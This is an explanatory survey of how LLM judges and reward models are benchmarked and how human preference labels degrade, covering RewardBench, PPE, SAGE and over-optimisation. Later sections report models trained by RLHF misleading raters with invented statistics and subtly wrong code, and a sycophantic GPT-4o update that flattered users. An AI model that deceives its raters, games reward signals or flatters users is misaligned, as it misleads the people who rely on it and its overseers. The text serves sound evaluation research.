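Suppose the raters in the worked example chose quickly and were swayed by length, and that with more care they would have preferred A on 48% of pairs instead of 54%. The corrected rate of 55% would then be too high by about 6 points, the difference between the hasty and careful labels. Its standard error would still be 2.3 points, because the standard error measures only random variation. If the judge had been less swayed by length than the raters were, the correction would make the judge's estimate worse.

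Several assumptions can fail in this way:

- **The human label has no bias of its own.** If people and the judge both favour long answers, the bias cancels when the developer subtracts one from the other, and the judge looks fine.
- **Slips don't matter on average.** Accidental choices push a win rate towards 50%. If people who prefer A on 54% of pairs record the wrong choice 10% of the time, their labels will show 53.2%.
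- **The labelled pairs are a random sample.** If raters skip difficult pairs, the developer measures the judge's lean on easy ones and applies it to all of them.
- **The raters represent the users.** A correction based on engineers' choices will move the estimate towards what engineers like, even if most users aren't engineers.
- **The judge's error rates describe the judge.** Shen and colleagues' method counts a disagreement as the judge's error even when the person was wrong, so poor human labels make a good judge look unreliable.

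More labels from the same raters won't fix a bias they share or show whether the labels measure preferences at all. The developer can apply the correction a second time by having experts or more careful raters relabel some of the human-labelled pairs and subtracting the average difference. This is expensive. If the experts relabel 100 pairs and disagree with the original raters on 20 of them, the second correction alone adds a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly twice that of the first correction.

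## Benchmarks for judges and where their correct answers come from

A benchmark for judges is a fixed set of prompts, each with two or more responses, one of which is marked as the best. A developer runs a judge on the set and counts how often it picks the marked response. Developers can compare their judges because everyone uses the same items, but wrong marks make the comparison less reliable.

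Researchers usually determine which of two responses a judge should prefer by collecting human votes, checking the responses against a known answer, or deliberately damaging one response. Suppose the question is who the president of South Africa is, and the two responses are GPT-4's answer, which names Cyril Ramaphosa, and "Jacob Zuma". People could vote for GPT-4's answer, or a program could look for Ramaphosa's name. Researchers could also copy GPT-4's answer and change the name to Jacob Zuma, so that the copy is known to be worse.

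Human votes reflect people's mistakes and their preference for longer responses, and an automatic check covers only one aspect of a response. Deliberately adding errors to a response lets the researcher decide exactly what the judge has to notice, though these errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own.

### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced what the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) calls the first comprehensive benchmark for reward models. Its main set has 2,985 pairs of responses with a clear reason to prefer one, such as a bug or a wrong fact in the other, and people verified the preference labels. It doesn't rely on held-out pairs from older human preference datasets because disagreement between raters limits accuracy on those to between 60% and 70%.

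| Category | Pairs | Better and worse responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | Answers from a strong and a weak model, or with high and low MT-Bench ratings |
| Chat Hard | 456 | Answers with similar ratings, or a good answer and one that misses the question |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal and a harmful answer, or a helpful answer and a needless refusal |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct and buggy code, or a human maths solution and a model's wrong one |

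The score is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the marked response, averaged over the categories. Guessing gives 50%. A judge could do well on the maths pairs by recognising human writing without checking the maths.

The original score also gave half weight to pairs from the older human datasets. Lambert and colleagues tested Tülu 2 70B, a chat model, as a judge. It scored 97.5% on Chat, where it had to tell a strong model's answer from a weak one's, but only 52.8% on the older pairs, little better than chance at predicting which answer people had chosen.

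### RewardBench 2

The best model in the 2024 RewardBench paper scored 89.0% on the benchmark, and later models passed 95%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder successor with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unreleased questions from real chatbot users. The judge usually has to pick the one good response out of four.

| Domain | Prompts | How the researchers marked the best response |
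|---|---|---|
| Focus | 495 | The other three responses answer an altered prompt; people checked the method, not every item |
| Factuality | 475 | Two LLMs had to agree on which responses were accurate; people spot-checked |
| Safety | 450 | GPT-4o applied written criteria; people verified every item |
| Maths | 183 | Majority vote among model answers; people verified every item |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Code checked rules such as "Answer without the letter u"; people verified every item |
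| Ties | 102 | People wrote and verified the items with help from AI models |

Focus and Factuality make up 52% of the prompts, so people did not individually verify about half of the benchmark. If the two LLMs that marked the Factuality responses make the same factual error, a judge that also makes it will gain points.

Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on RewardBench, but part of that drop comes from the format. The Bradley-Terry formula extends to four responses like this:

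P(picks response 1) = e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

Suppose a judge picks the right response over any single rival 90% of the time, which is odds of 9 to 1. Against three such rivals at once, its accuracy falls to 9 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 75%, even though the items are no harder.

The Ties domain covers questions with several good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It also earns credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A model that gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1.0 meets both conditions. This rewards a judge for giving similar scores to equally correct answers, which ordinary preference pairs can't do.

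The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts on precise instructions count as much as the 495 on Focus. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model had the highest overall score in the published results, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus and 66.3% on precise instructions.

Researchers also adapt the benchmark, which makes scores harder to compare. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 prompts from each remaining domain for developing its method. That leaves 60 instruction prompts for testing, so a score of 66% on them has a standard error of about 6 points.

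### Preference Proxy Evaluations

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) object to benchmarks in which an LLM picks the better response and people then approve its choice. They argue that the LLM's bias can remain after this review.

This is plausible, because people may approve a verdict they wouldn't have reached themselves, as many did in the MT-Bench study. Suppose an LLM disagrees with people on 20 of 100 pairs, and reviewers approve 15 of those verdicts and all 80 others. The benchmark then has 95 pairs, and on 15 of them (16%), the response marked correct is not the one people would have chosen. The LLM that gave the verdicts would score 100%. Frick and colleagues don't measure this effect, and it should be small when one response is plainly wrong.

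Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is a benchmark that uses only human votes and checkable answers. Its developers object to adding errors to answers on purpose, because a judge used in training has to spot the errors a model makes naturally.

The votes are 16,038 comparisons by 6,120 Chatbot Arena users, covering 20 models and more than 121 languages. The part with checkable answers has 2,555 prompts from public tests of knowledge, maths, science, coding and instruction following. A model answered each prompt 32 times, and the test's checker marked every answer right or wrong. The researchers generally dropped prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were right. Since all 32 answers to a prompt come from the same model, a judge can't succeed by recognising which model is stronger.

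The researchers also used the 32 answers to test for over-optimisation. They had a judge pick the answer it rated highest from sets that grew from 1 answer to 32. A good judge's picks keep improving as the set grows, but a flawed judge's picks improve and then get worse, because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the judge rates very highly. Many reward models showed this decline on the coding problems.

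*Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a summary of the project by Frick, Li and colleagues, gives detailed scores. The two vote columns below cover hard prompts only. The rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 20 models matches the ranking from people's votes.

| Judge | Votes matched | Rank correlation | Correct answers picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.3% | 0.97 | 68% |
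| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% |
| NaiveVerbosityModel | 59.8% | 0.34 | 46% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% |

NaiveVerbosityModel is a baseline that, judging by its name, uses only length. It matched more votes than NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model, but it ranked the models badly and did worse than guessing on checkable answers. The Skywork model matched the fewest votes in the table, yet ranked the 20 models almost exactly as people did. Its mistakes on single pairs must have largely cancelled out over many comparisons. It is a reasonable choice for ranking models, but training uses the judge's verdicts on single responses.

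### Which scores predict a good policy

Frick and colleagues trained a policy with each of nine reward models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model ranked highest became the preferred response, and one drawn at random from its ranking became the rejected one. The researchers used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each set of pairs, then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena without revealing what they were and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

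Only five of the nine policies got a higher rating than the original Llama. The best scored 1216 against the original's 1178, which means it would win about 55% of the votes between them.

Accuracy on single votes was the best predictor of a policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77, while rank correlation had almost no predictive value. A judge's accuracy on its weaker types of prompt was a slightly better predictor than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot.

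Across nine reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings of the policies those models produced. NVIDIA's reward model scored high on RewardBench but produced the lowest-rated policy. However, the researchers chose all nine models from RewardBench's high scorers, so the result doesn't show that RewardBench fails to separate good judges from bad ones.

The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain. With nine reward models, its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers had compared a dozen metrics across several types of prompt. Much of the correlation comes from Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which four of PPE's authors helped to develop. When calculated from the published accuracies on hard prompts, it is about 0.7 with all nine reward models and about 0.3 without those two. The votes on the policies also came from the same site as the benchmark's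 votes, so both reflect the same users' tastes.

Malik and colleagues ran a similar test with RewardBench 2, using other benchmarks instead of votes to measure the results. Its scores predicted well how useful a reward model was for choosing the best of several answers. They predicted reinforcement learning results less well, because those results could be much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A developer therefore can't choose a reward model by its leaderboard rank alone.

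### Public voting leaderboards

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard that rates each model by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to users' votes. Several objections to such leaderboards also apply to benchmarks built from the same votes.

The length baseline's 59.8% suggests that voters reward style. The site's researchers responded with style-controlled ratings, which remove the estimated effect of length and formatting. When Frick and colleagues repeated their analysis with these ratings, accuracy on votes predicted the ratings slightly less well than before, while scores on checkable answers predicted them just as well. However, someone comparing five phones may be right to prefer a table, and style control treats that preference as a bias.

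Critics can also point out that nobody checks whether voters read carefully or know the subject. Frick and colleagues rely on having many voters to offset carelessness. Their users cast fewer than three votes each on average, so no individual has much influence. Having many voters won't correct a mistake that most of them make, which is a good reason to pair votes with checkable questions, as PPE does.

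The votes measure what visitors to one website prefer on the prompts they chose to enter, 55% of which were in English. Frick and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the votes an unbiased estimate of real-world human preference.

Companies can also tune their models to a leaderboard by training on published votes, or by testing several versions privately and releasing the one with the highest rating. Private testing is possible, since the PPE experiment put nine unreleased policies on the site. Its ratings had a standard error of about 5 points, so if nine versions were equally good, the highest-rated one would appear about 7 points better than average by luck. Frick and colleagues note that if votes leak, the site can always collect new ones. New votes would also remove the 7 points due to luck, provided the site rates the released version only on votes cast after the company chose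 it.

These objections weaken a leaderboard as a measure of quality. They matter less to a developer who wants to know what a broad group of chatbot users will choose, which checkable answers and damaged responses don't measure.

### JudgeBench and RM-Bench

JudgeBench builds its pairs of answers from difficult test sets such as LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, so judges are scored on whether they pick the correct answer. RM-Bench tests whether a judge can detect small changes in content and ignore style.

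Scores on these benchmarks also depend on how researchers handle response order. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, give an LLM judge each pair in both orders and count its answer as correct only if it picks the marked response both times. A judge that picks at random each time scores 25% under this rule. Order doesn't affect a reward model, so one that assigns random scores still gets 50%.

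Selene, an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge, scored 80.2% on RewardBench and 24.9% on JudgeBench under this rule, so it did no better than chance on JudgeBench's hard questions. A reward model that scored 50% on JudgeBench would also be at chance, even though its score is about twice Selene's.

### The comparison of 31 reward models

Liu and colleagues, whose Skywork team used human-checked pairs to guide LLM labelling, compared 31 open reward models on RewardBench and on newer benchmarks. Scores were positively correlated overall, but as RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to more than 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. Four judges from their wider results illustrate this inconsistency.

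| Judge | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| Skywork v0.2, 8B | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 64.7 | 62.9 |
| GPT-4o | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 0.6B | 85.2 | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 67.6 |

The smallest Skywork-V2 model scores almost 8 points lower than its 8-billion-parameter predecessor on RewardBench, but higher in all four columns on the right. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have picked the older model. Of the four models, GPT-4o is the best at predicting votes and the worst on JudgeBench.

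Part of the explanation may be that developers were working from the same material. Sixteen of the top 20 models on RewardBench used the same base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data, so the results for the 31 reward models are far from independent. Liu and colleagues also had a stake in the result, since their new models did best on the newer benchmarks. But Frick and colleagues had already found that higher RewardBench scores didn't lead to better policies, and the self-taught judge trained on constructed pairs had kept improving on RewardBench while its agreement with MT-Bench voters stayed flat.

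### Human checks on deliberately altered pairs

When a researcher edits a response to test a judge, the edit may change more than intended. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in JudgeBiasBench, which covers 12 biases. They started with human-labelled pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference. For seven of the biases, including length, confident tone and attractive formatting, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both responses, removing the feature from the better one and adding it to the worse one. They then measured how often this misled a judge:

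bias sensitivity = verdicts that went from right to wrong / verdicts that were right before the edit

Sometimes the edit makes the worse response better. In a training set that the researchers built with similar methods, a user wrote "I want to argue with you", and the formatted version of the rejected response became a useful guide to debating. To remove such cases from the benchmark, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the edited responses and kept a pair only if the model's verdict matched the original human label. For length, they kept 291 of 500 pairs.

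Two PhD students then examined 100 of the surviving pairs across the seven biases and judged that the originally preferred response was still better in 97 of them. With a sample of this size, the true figure could be from about 91% to 99%.

If an edit reverses which response is better, a perfect judge will change its verdict, and the benchmark will count that as bias. The students found such reversals in 2 of 16 formatting pairs, or 12.5%. OpenAI's o4-mini has a bias sensitivity of 13.7% for formatting, so it might have almost no formatting bias, although 16 pairs are too few to be sure. Reversals are less likely to explain its 30.5% sensitivity for length, because the students found none among the 16 length pairs.

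The students saw the original label before they answered, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. They also saw only pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had kept. If Gemini sometimes wrongly prefers the longer response, it will have discarded correctly labeled pairs in which the longer response was worse, and the benchmark will be too easy for judges with the same bias. A human check of some of the 209 discarded length pairs would show how often this happened.

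Even so, the edited pairs reveal differences between reward models that ordinary human-labelled pairs don't. Two reward models based on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model both chose the right response about 83% of the time before the edits. After the edits, one changed 11% of its correct verdicts and the other changed 23%.

### Assessing judges by their consistency

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, propose SAGE, a test that uses no human labels and measures only whether a judge contradicts itself. They argue that people disagree too often to provide a gold standard, overlook subtle errors in long answers, and favour answers that match their own false beliefs.

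SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs per question. The judge sees every pair in both orders and may declare a tie. The researchers calculate two numbers:

- **Intra-pair instability** is the share of pairs on which the judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places.
- **Total order violation** is the smallest number of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in both orders, at least two verdicts must change.

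In the easy version, six models of very different strength wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, so the judge has to make finer distinctions, as it would when used to train a policy.

| Judge | Instability, easy | Instability, hard | Order violation, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 39% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% | 6.7 |
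| Llama-3.1-8B | 22% | 57% | 8.9 |

A full run takes 19,500 verdicts and costs less than $7, while the researchers estimate that the same work by people would cost about $82,000. Instability fell by 16% when a judge wrote its criteria once for each question and applied them to every pair.

Feng and colleagues go further and argue that consistency can stand in for accuracy. If a correct ranking exists, a judge must have made at least as many errors as the number of verdicts that would have to change to make it consistent. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's order violation of 4.1 out of 30 on the hard version means that at least about 14% of its verdicts were wrong. This reasoning is valid, but it gives only a minimum error rate, and a perfectly consistent judge could still be wrong every time.

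A judge that always picks the longer response would have zero instability and zero order violation, because swapping the answers doesn't change which is longer and lengths always form a consistent ranking. It would beat every model in the table on these measures, but PPE's length baseline picked the correct answer only 46% of the time.

Ordinary reward models get perfect results, even with random weights, because they score each response separately and those scores always produce a ranking.

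Feng and colleagues have evidence that more consistent judges are also more accurate. Across 13 LLMs, instability had a rank correlation of 0.89 with error rates on RewardBench 2 and 0.80 with those on LLMBar, a set of response pairs in which the wrong response looks appealing. This is probably because more capable general-purpose LLMs are both steadier and more accurate. Training a judge for consistency might produce one that reliably applies a simple but wrong rule, and none of the 13 was a judge of that kind. The researchers also needed the marked answers in both benchmarks to find the correlation.

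They also tested 20 graduate-level students, found an instability of 33% on the hard answers, and concluded that human annotation is unreliable as a gold standard. But they gave the two orders of each pair to different people, so the 33% measures how often two people disagreed, while the LLM figures measure how often one judge contradicted itself. Ignoring ties, two people would disagree that often if each chose the majority view 79% of the time. A vote of five such people would recover the majority view about 93% of the time. The students took an average of 10.4 minutes per hard pair, so five votes would take 52 minutes in total.

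## How human labels lose value as models improve

Human preference labels lose value for two reasons. The policy changes during training, so old labels describe responses it no longer produces. And as models take on harder tasks, raters may no longer be able to tell which response is better, so even labels on new responses can be wrong. Collecting new labels from the same raters helps with the first problem but not the second.

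### Why developers label the current policy's responses

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on answers of 50 to 300 words. People usually preferred the longer answers in that range because they contained more information, so the reward model learned to reward length. If the policy later writes 900-word answers, the reward model will give them its highest scores, because no label shows that people find them tedious. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use a similar example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and say they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people wanted short ones.

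Developers therefore try to collect labels on-policy, meaning on responses from the model they are about to train or a closely related one. Lambert says the need for this is not well documented. He infers it partly from early versions of Claude and from Llama 2, for which Meta collected preference data in 14 stages. The RewardBench 2 experiments also suggest this need, since reinforcement learning could go much worse when the reward model and policy came from different model families.

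Training moves the policy towards the responses that the labels cover least. The simplest case is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one the judge scores highest. With n = 1,000, that response typically ranks in the top 0.1% of the policy's responses by the judge's score. If people label 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, only about 20 of the 20,000 responses will be in that top 0.1%. Very few labels therefore inform how the judge ranks the responses it scores highest.

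Not every error in a judge makes the policy worse. If the judge's score is true quality plus independent random noise, choosing high scores also selects lucky noise, and quality rises by less than the score. When both are normally distributed:

quality gain = score gain × quality variance / (quality variance + noise variance)

If the noise variance is a third of the quality variance, a score gain of 2 brings a quality gain of 1.5. Quality still rises, but more slowly than the score. It can fall when a pattern that held in the labelled responses does not hold outside them, as in the example of the 900-word answers. Gao and colleagues expect this second kind of error to be the main reason heavy training lowers quality.

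### The over-optimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured how quality rises and then falls as training continues. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" judge in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the score the gold judge gave the policy's responses.

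They measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of its Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, and the gain in gold score followed this curve:

gain = d(a − bd)

Here a is how fast quality improves at first, and b is how fast the judge's errors reduce the improvement. The slope of the curve is a − 2bd, so the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). At twice that distance, the gain is back to zero. The table shows the gain, in standard deviations of the gold score, for a = 1 and b = 0.25, values chosen only for illustration.

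| Responses per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early loses little of the gain. A policy that has moved half the optimal distance already has three-quarters of the maximum gain. A developer who doesn't know where the peak is should therefore aim to stop before it. Gao and colleagues chose the formula for the curve using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000.

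For reinforcement learning, a slightly different curve fitted best:

gain = d(a − b log d)

The gold score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. The researchers also tested the usual guard against over-optimisation, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

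A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better responses than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same distance. This is weak evidence, from only two model sizes, that this first problem depends on how far a policy has moved from the labelled responses rather than on how capable it is.

Because the gold judge was a model, the curves show only how far a reward model departs from the source of its labels. They don't measure the gap between what raters mark and what people want, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. The gold judge and the smaller reward models were also built on GPT-3, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same rise and fall with human judges in 2020, so it isn't an artefact of this setup.

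### What newer work adds

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that direct preference optimisation is prone to over-optimisation even though it trains no separate reward model. The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods of this kind, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of people's. Adding a correction for length didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

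A developer might hope to solve the problem by buying many more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove a limit on how much this can help in a simplified setting where response quality follows a normal distribution:

gain ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

In this formula, σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of labelled comparisons, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant one, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

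If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, so the gain can't exceed 3.9σ, and allowing a divergence above 7.6 doesn't raise that limit. With 100 times as many labels, the limit rises to 4.9σ, an increase of 27%.

Aouad and colleagues tested this by training reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and recording the best gold score each could produce. For the smallest reward model, the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. But log M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence that gains grow slowly is much stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

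All the labelled responses came from the model before optimisation, so the experiment measures the value of buying more labels on old responses. The data may not closely match human datasets, which usually cover many prompts with a few pairs each. The researchers used 300 pairs for every prompt, so their smallest set covered only two prompts. They leave a test with human preferences to future work.

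### Wrong answers that convince raters

The second problem arises when raters can't recognise the better response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model's errors harder to spot. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

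For the reading task, the researchers trained two policies, one with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other with a reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how the students checked code. The students wrote only a couple of simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

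| Training signal | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how policies respond to flawed rewards, reports that it fell by 1.8 points in the case where approval rose by 9.4. In the first row, the raters ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed.

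After training, one model backed a wrong answer about academic publishing with invented statistics, and a rater cited them in a comment as a reason to agree. Trained models also wrote incorrect programs that passed all of the raters' own tests and were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic.

#### The flaws in the experiment

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) found serious problems in the earlier paper's code. During training, the reading model was given only the first part of each story, about a tenth of the average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from that excerpt, so the model had little chance of being right. The reward model was given none of the story and could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

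Chandna and colleagues reran the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories and a newer Llama model, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. In the programming task, they found that the policy had received incomplete descriptions of about a third of the problems, and that a tight length limit might have encouraged dense code.

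The human results still stand after the critique. Careful readers with the story in front of them accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from models trained to sound convincing. But the critique removes most of the evidence that ordinary training produces such models, at least for the reading task. Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human study. They also think the general risk is real.

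Neither study tests raters who know less than the model. The policies had only about 7 billion parameters, and the raters could see everything they needed to find the right answer but ran out of time. A model that knows more than its raters could presumably mislead them more easily, but these results don't show how much more easily.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a clearer case from a real product, an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and started to withdraw it three days later.

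The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so they probably made the sycophancy worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

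Standard evaluations before release looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released it because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

These users didn't necessarily lack knowledge. Someone who has just described a plan to quit their job may sincerely like an answer that praises the plan, and find out months later that it was bad advice. A rating given right after the answer can't reflect what the user learns later. Lambert mentions a related open question, which he credits to John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the responses. A separate rater has less reason to enjoy the flattery, but may not know what the user needed.

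#### How a slight bias becomes a strong one

Raters need only a weak preference for agreement to produce a very agreeable policy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how optimisation increases such a bias. In the simplest case, every response that agrees with a user's false belief gets one score and every response that corrects it gets another. A policy trained to the optimum then has:

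new odds of agreeing = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Suppose raters choose the agreeing response 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that to a score gap of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the odds of agreeing rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. A model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training would agree with 76% afterwards. One that started at 1% would reach only 7%, so a model that already gives the correct answer with high probability is much better protected.

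Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the reward for responses that agree with the user by just enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level. They define sycophancy as agreement with a false belief, so someone still has to know which beliefs are false.

### Fresh labels at intervals

The direct remedy for outdated labels is to stop every so often, collect labels on the policy's new responses, retrain the reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of splitting the same total distance into k rounds:

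gain = d(a − b log d + b log k)

The gain is bd at the distance where a single round would peak, so k rounds multiply it by 1 + log k. Two rounds would give 1.7 times the gain, and four would give 2.4 times. These figures are probably optimistic because the calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues didn't test the calculation, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short. Fresh labels leave a unchanged, so the loss from random noise in the judge's scores remains.

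Four rounds of 10,000 labels at a dollar each cost $40,000, but timing can be harder to manage than cost. According to Lambert, developers have to book specialists in maths or coding weeks ahead and can't always delay the work if the model isn't ready. A team may then have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts.

A cheaper option is to have a judge model label most of the new responses and use a small set of human labels to correct for its bias. The responses that people label have to come from the new policy, because a correction measured on an older policy's responses would miss any bias that appears only on the new ones.

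Fresh labels don't correct errors that raters share. The thumbs-up ratings used in the GPT-4o update came from people using ChatGPT, so they were about as close to the product as feedback can get. If raters slightly prefer answers that agree with them, each new round of labels will contain that preference, and each round of training can amplify it.

### Expert raters

Experts can catch mistakes that ordinary raters miss, such as a plausible but outdated drug dose. In 2025, NVIDIA used qualified raters for the science questions in HelpSteer3-Preference, but it didn't have ordinary raters label the same pairs, so the results don't show how much the qualifications improved the labels.

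In another example from 2025, OpenAI's testers noticed something wrong with the GPT-4o update that evaluations and user trials had not shown, which is a point in favour of expert judgment. But they were mostly concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy during the hands-on testing. OpenAI has since said it will give such checks more weight and block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

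Expertise helps less if the experts have to hurry. Ordinary people produced both the ratings and the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task, but those who produced the answer key worked in panels of three to five and had no time limit. The raters had three minutes, used all of it, and still made many mistakes. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore do better by paying for fewer, slower judgments. But if a specialist charges $100 an hour and needs an hour for each pair, 10,000 labels cost $1 million.

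Experts also disagree, as the professionals in the *EuroExec* study often did, and some of that disagreement is about matters their training doesn't settle. A doctor can say that a treatment carries a 1% risk of serious harm, but whether an assistant should mention that risk before or after the benefits depends on what patients want to know and how they want to hear it.

### Raters helped by AI critiques or search

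Giving raters better tools is cheaper than hiring specialists for every pair. The best recent evidence that better tools help is from the Skywork team in 2025. Their human labels were much more useful when annotators had search engines and LLMs, though the team prioritised objective questions.

How much a tool helps depends on the kind of error. Searching the story would quickly expose an invented quotation but not a real one taken out of context, and Wen and colleagues found that trained models produced both. For programs, a model could generate harder tests than the student raters wrote. This would have addressed the main weakness in the programming task, where wrong programs could pass every test the raters thought of.

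AI critiques have a different weakness, which is that the critic may miss the same errors as the rater. Suppose a rater overlooks 50% of errors and a critic overlooks 40%. If their misses are unrelated, 20% of errors get past both. If the rater also overlooks every error the critic overlooks, 40% get past both, and the critic has caught only a fifth of what the rater missed. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers have rarely tested these forms of help on the subtle, misleading errors that matter here.

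Raters may also defer to the critic, as many people in the MT-Bench study did when they saw GPT-4's verdict. A sensible precaution is to have the critic give evidence that raters can check, such as a failing test or a passage that contradicts a claim, and leave out its overall verdict. Raters should also record a first choice before seeing the critique, so that the developer can measure how often critiques change their choices and whether the new choices are better.

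Wen and colleagues tried to detect misleading answers from a model's internal activations, without human raters. Their method did little better than guessing on their own models, though it had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

Tools help raters find facts and can inform a choice between two tones, but the rater still has to make that choice. If two replies to a grieving user are both accurate, a critic's preference for one is only another opinion.

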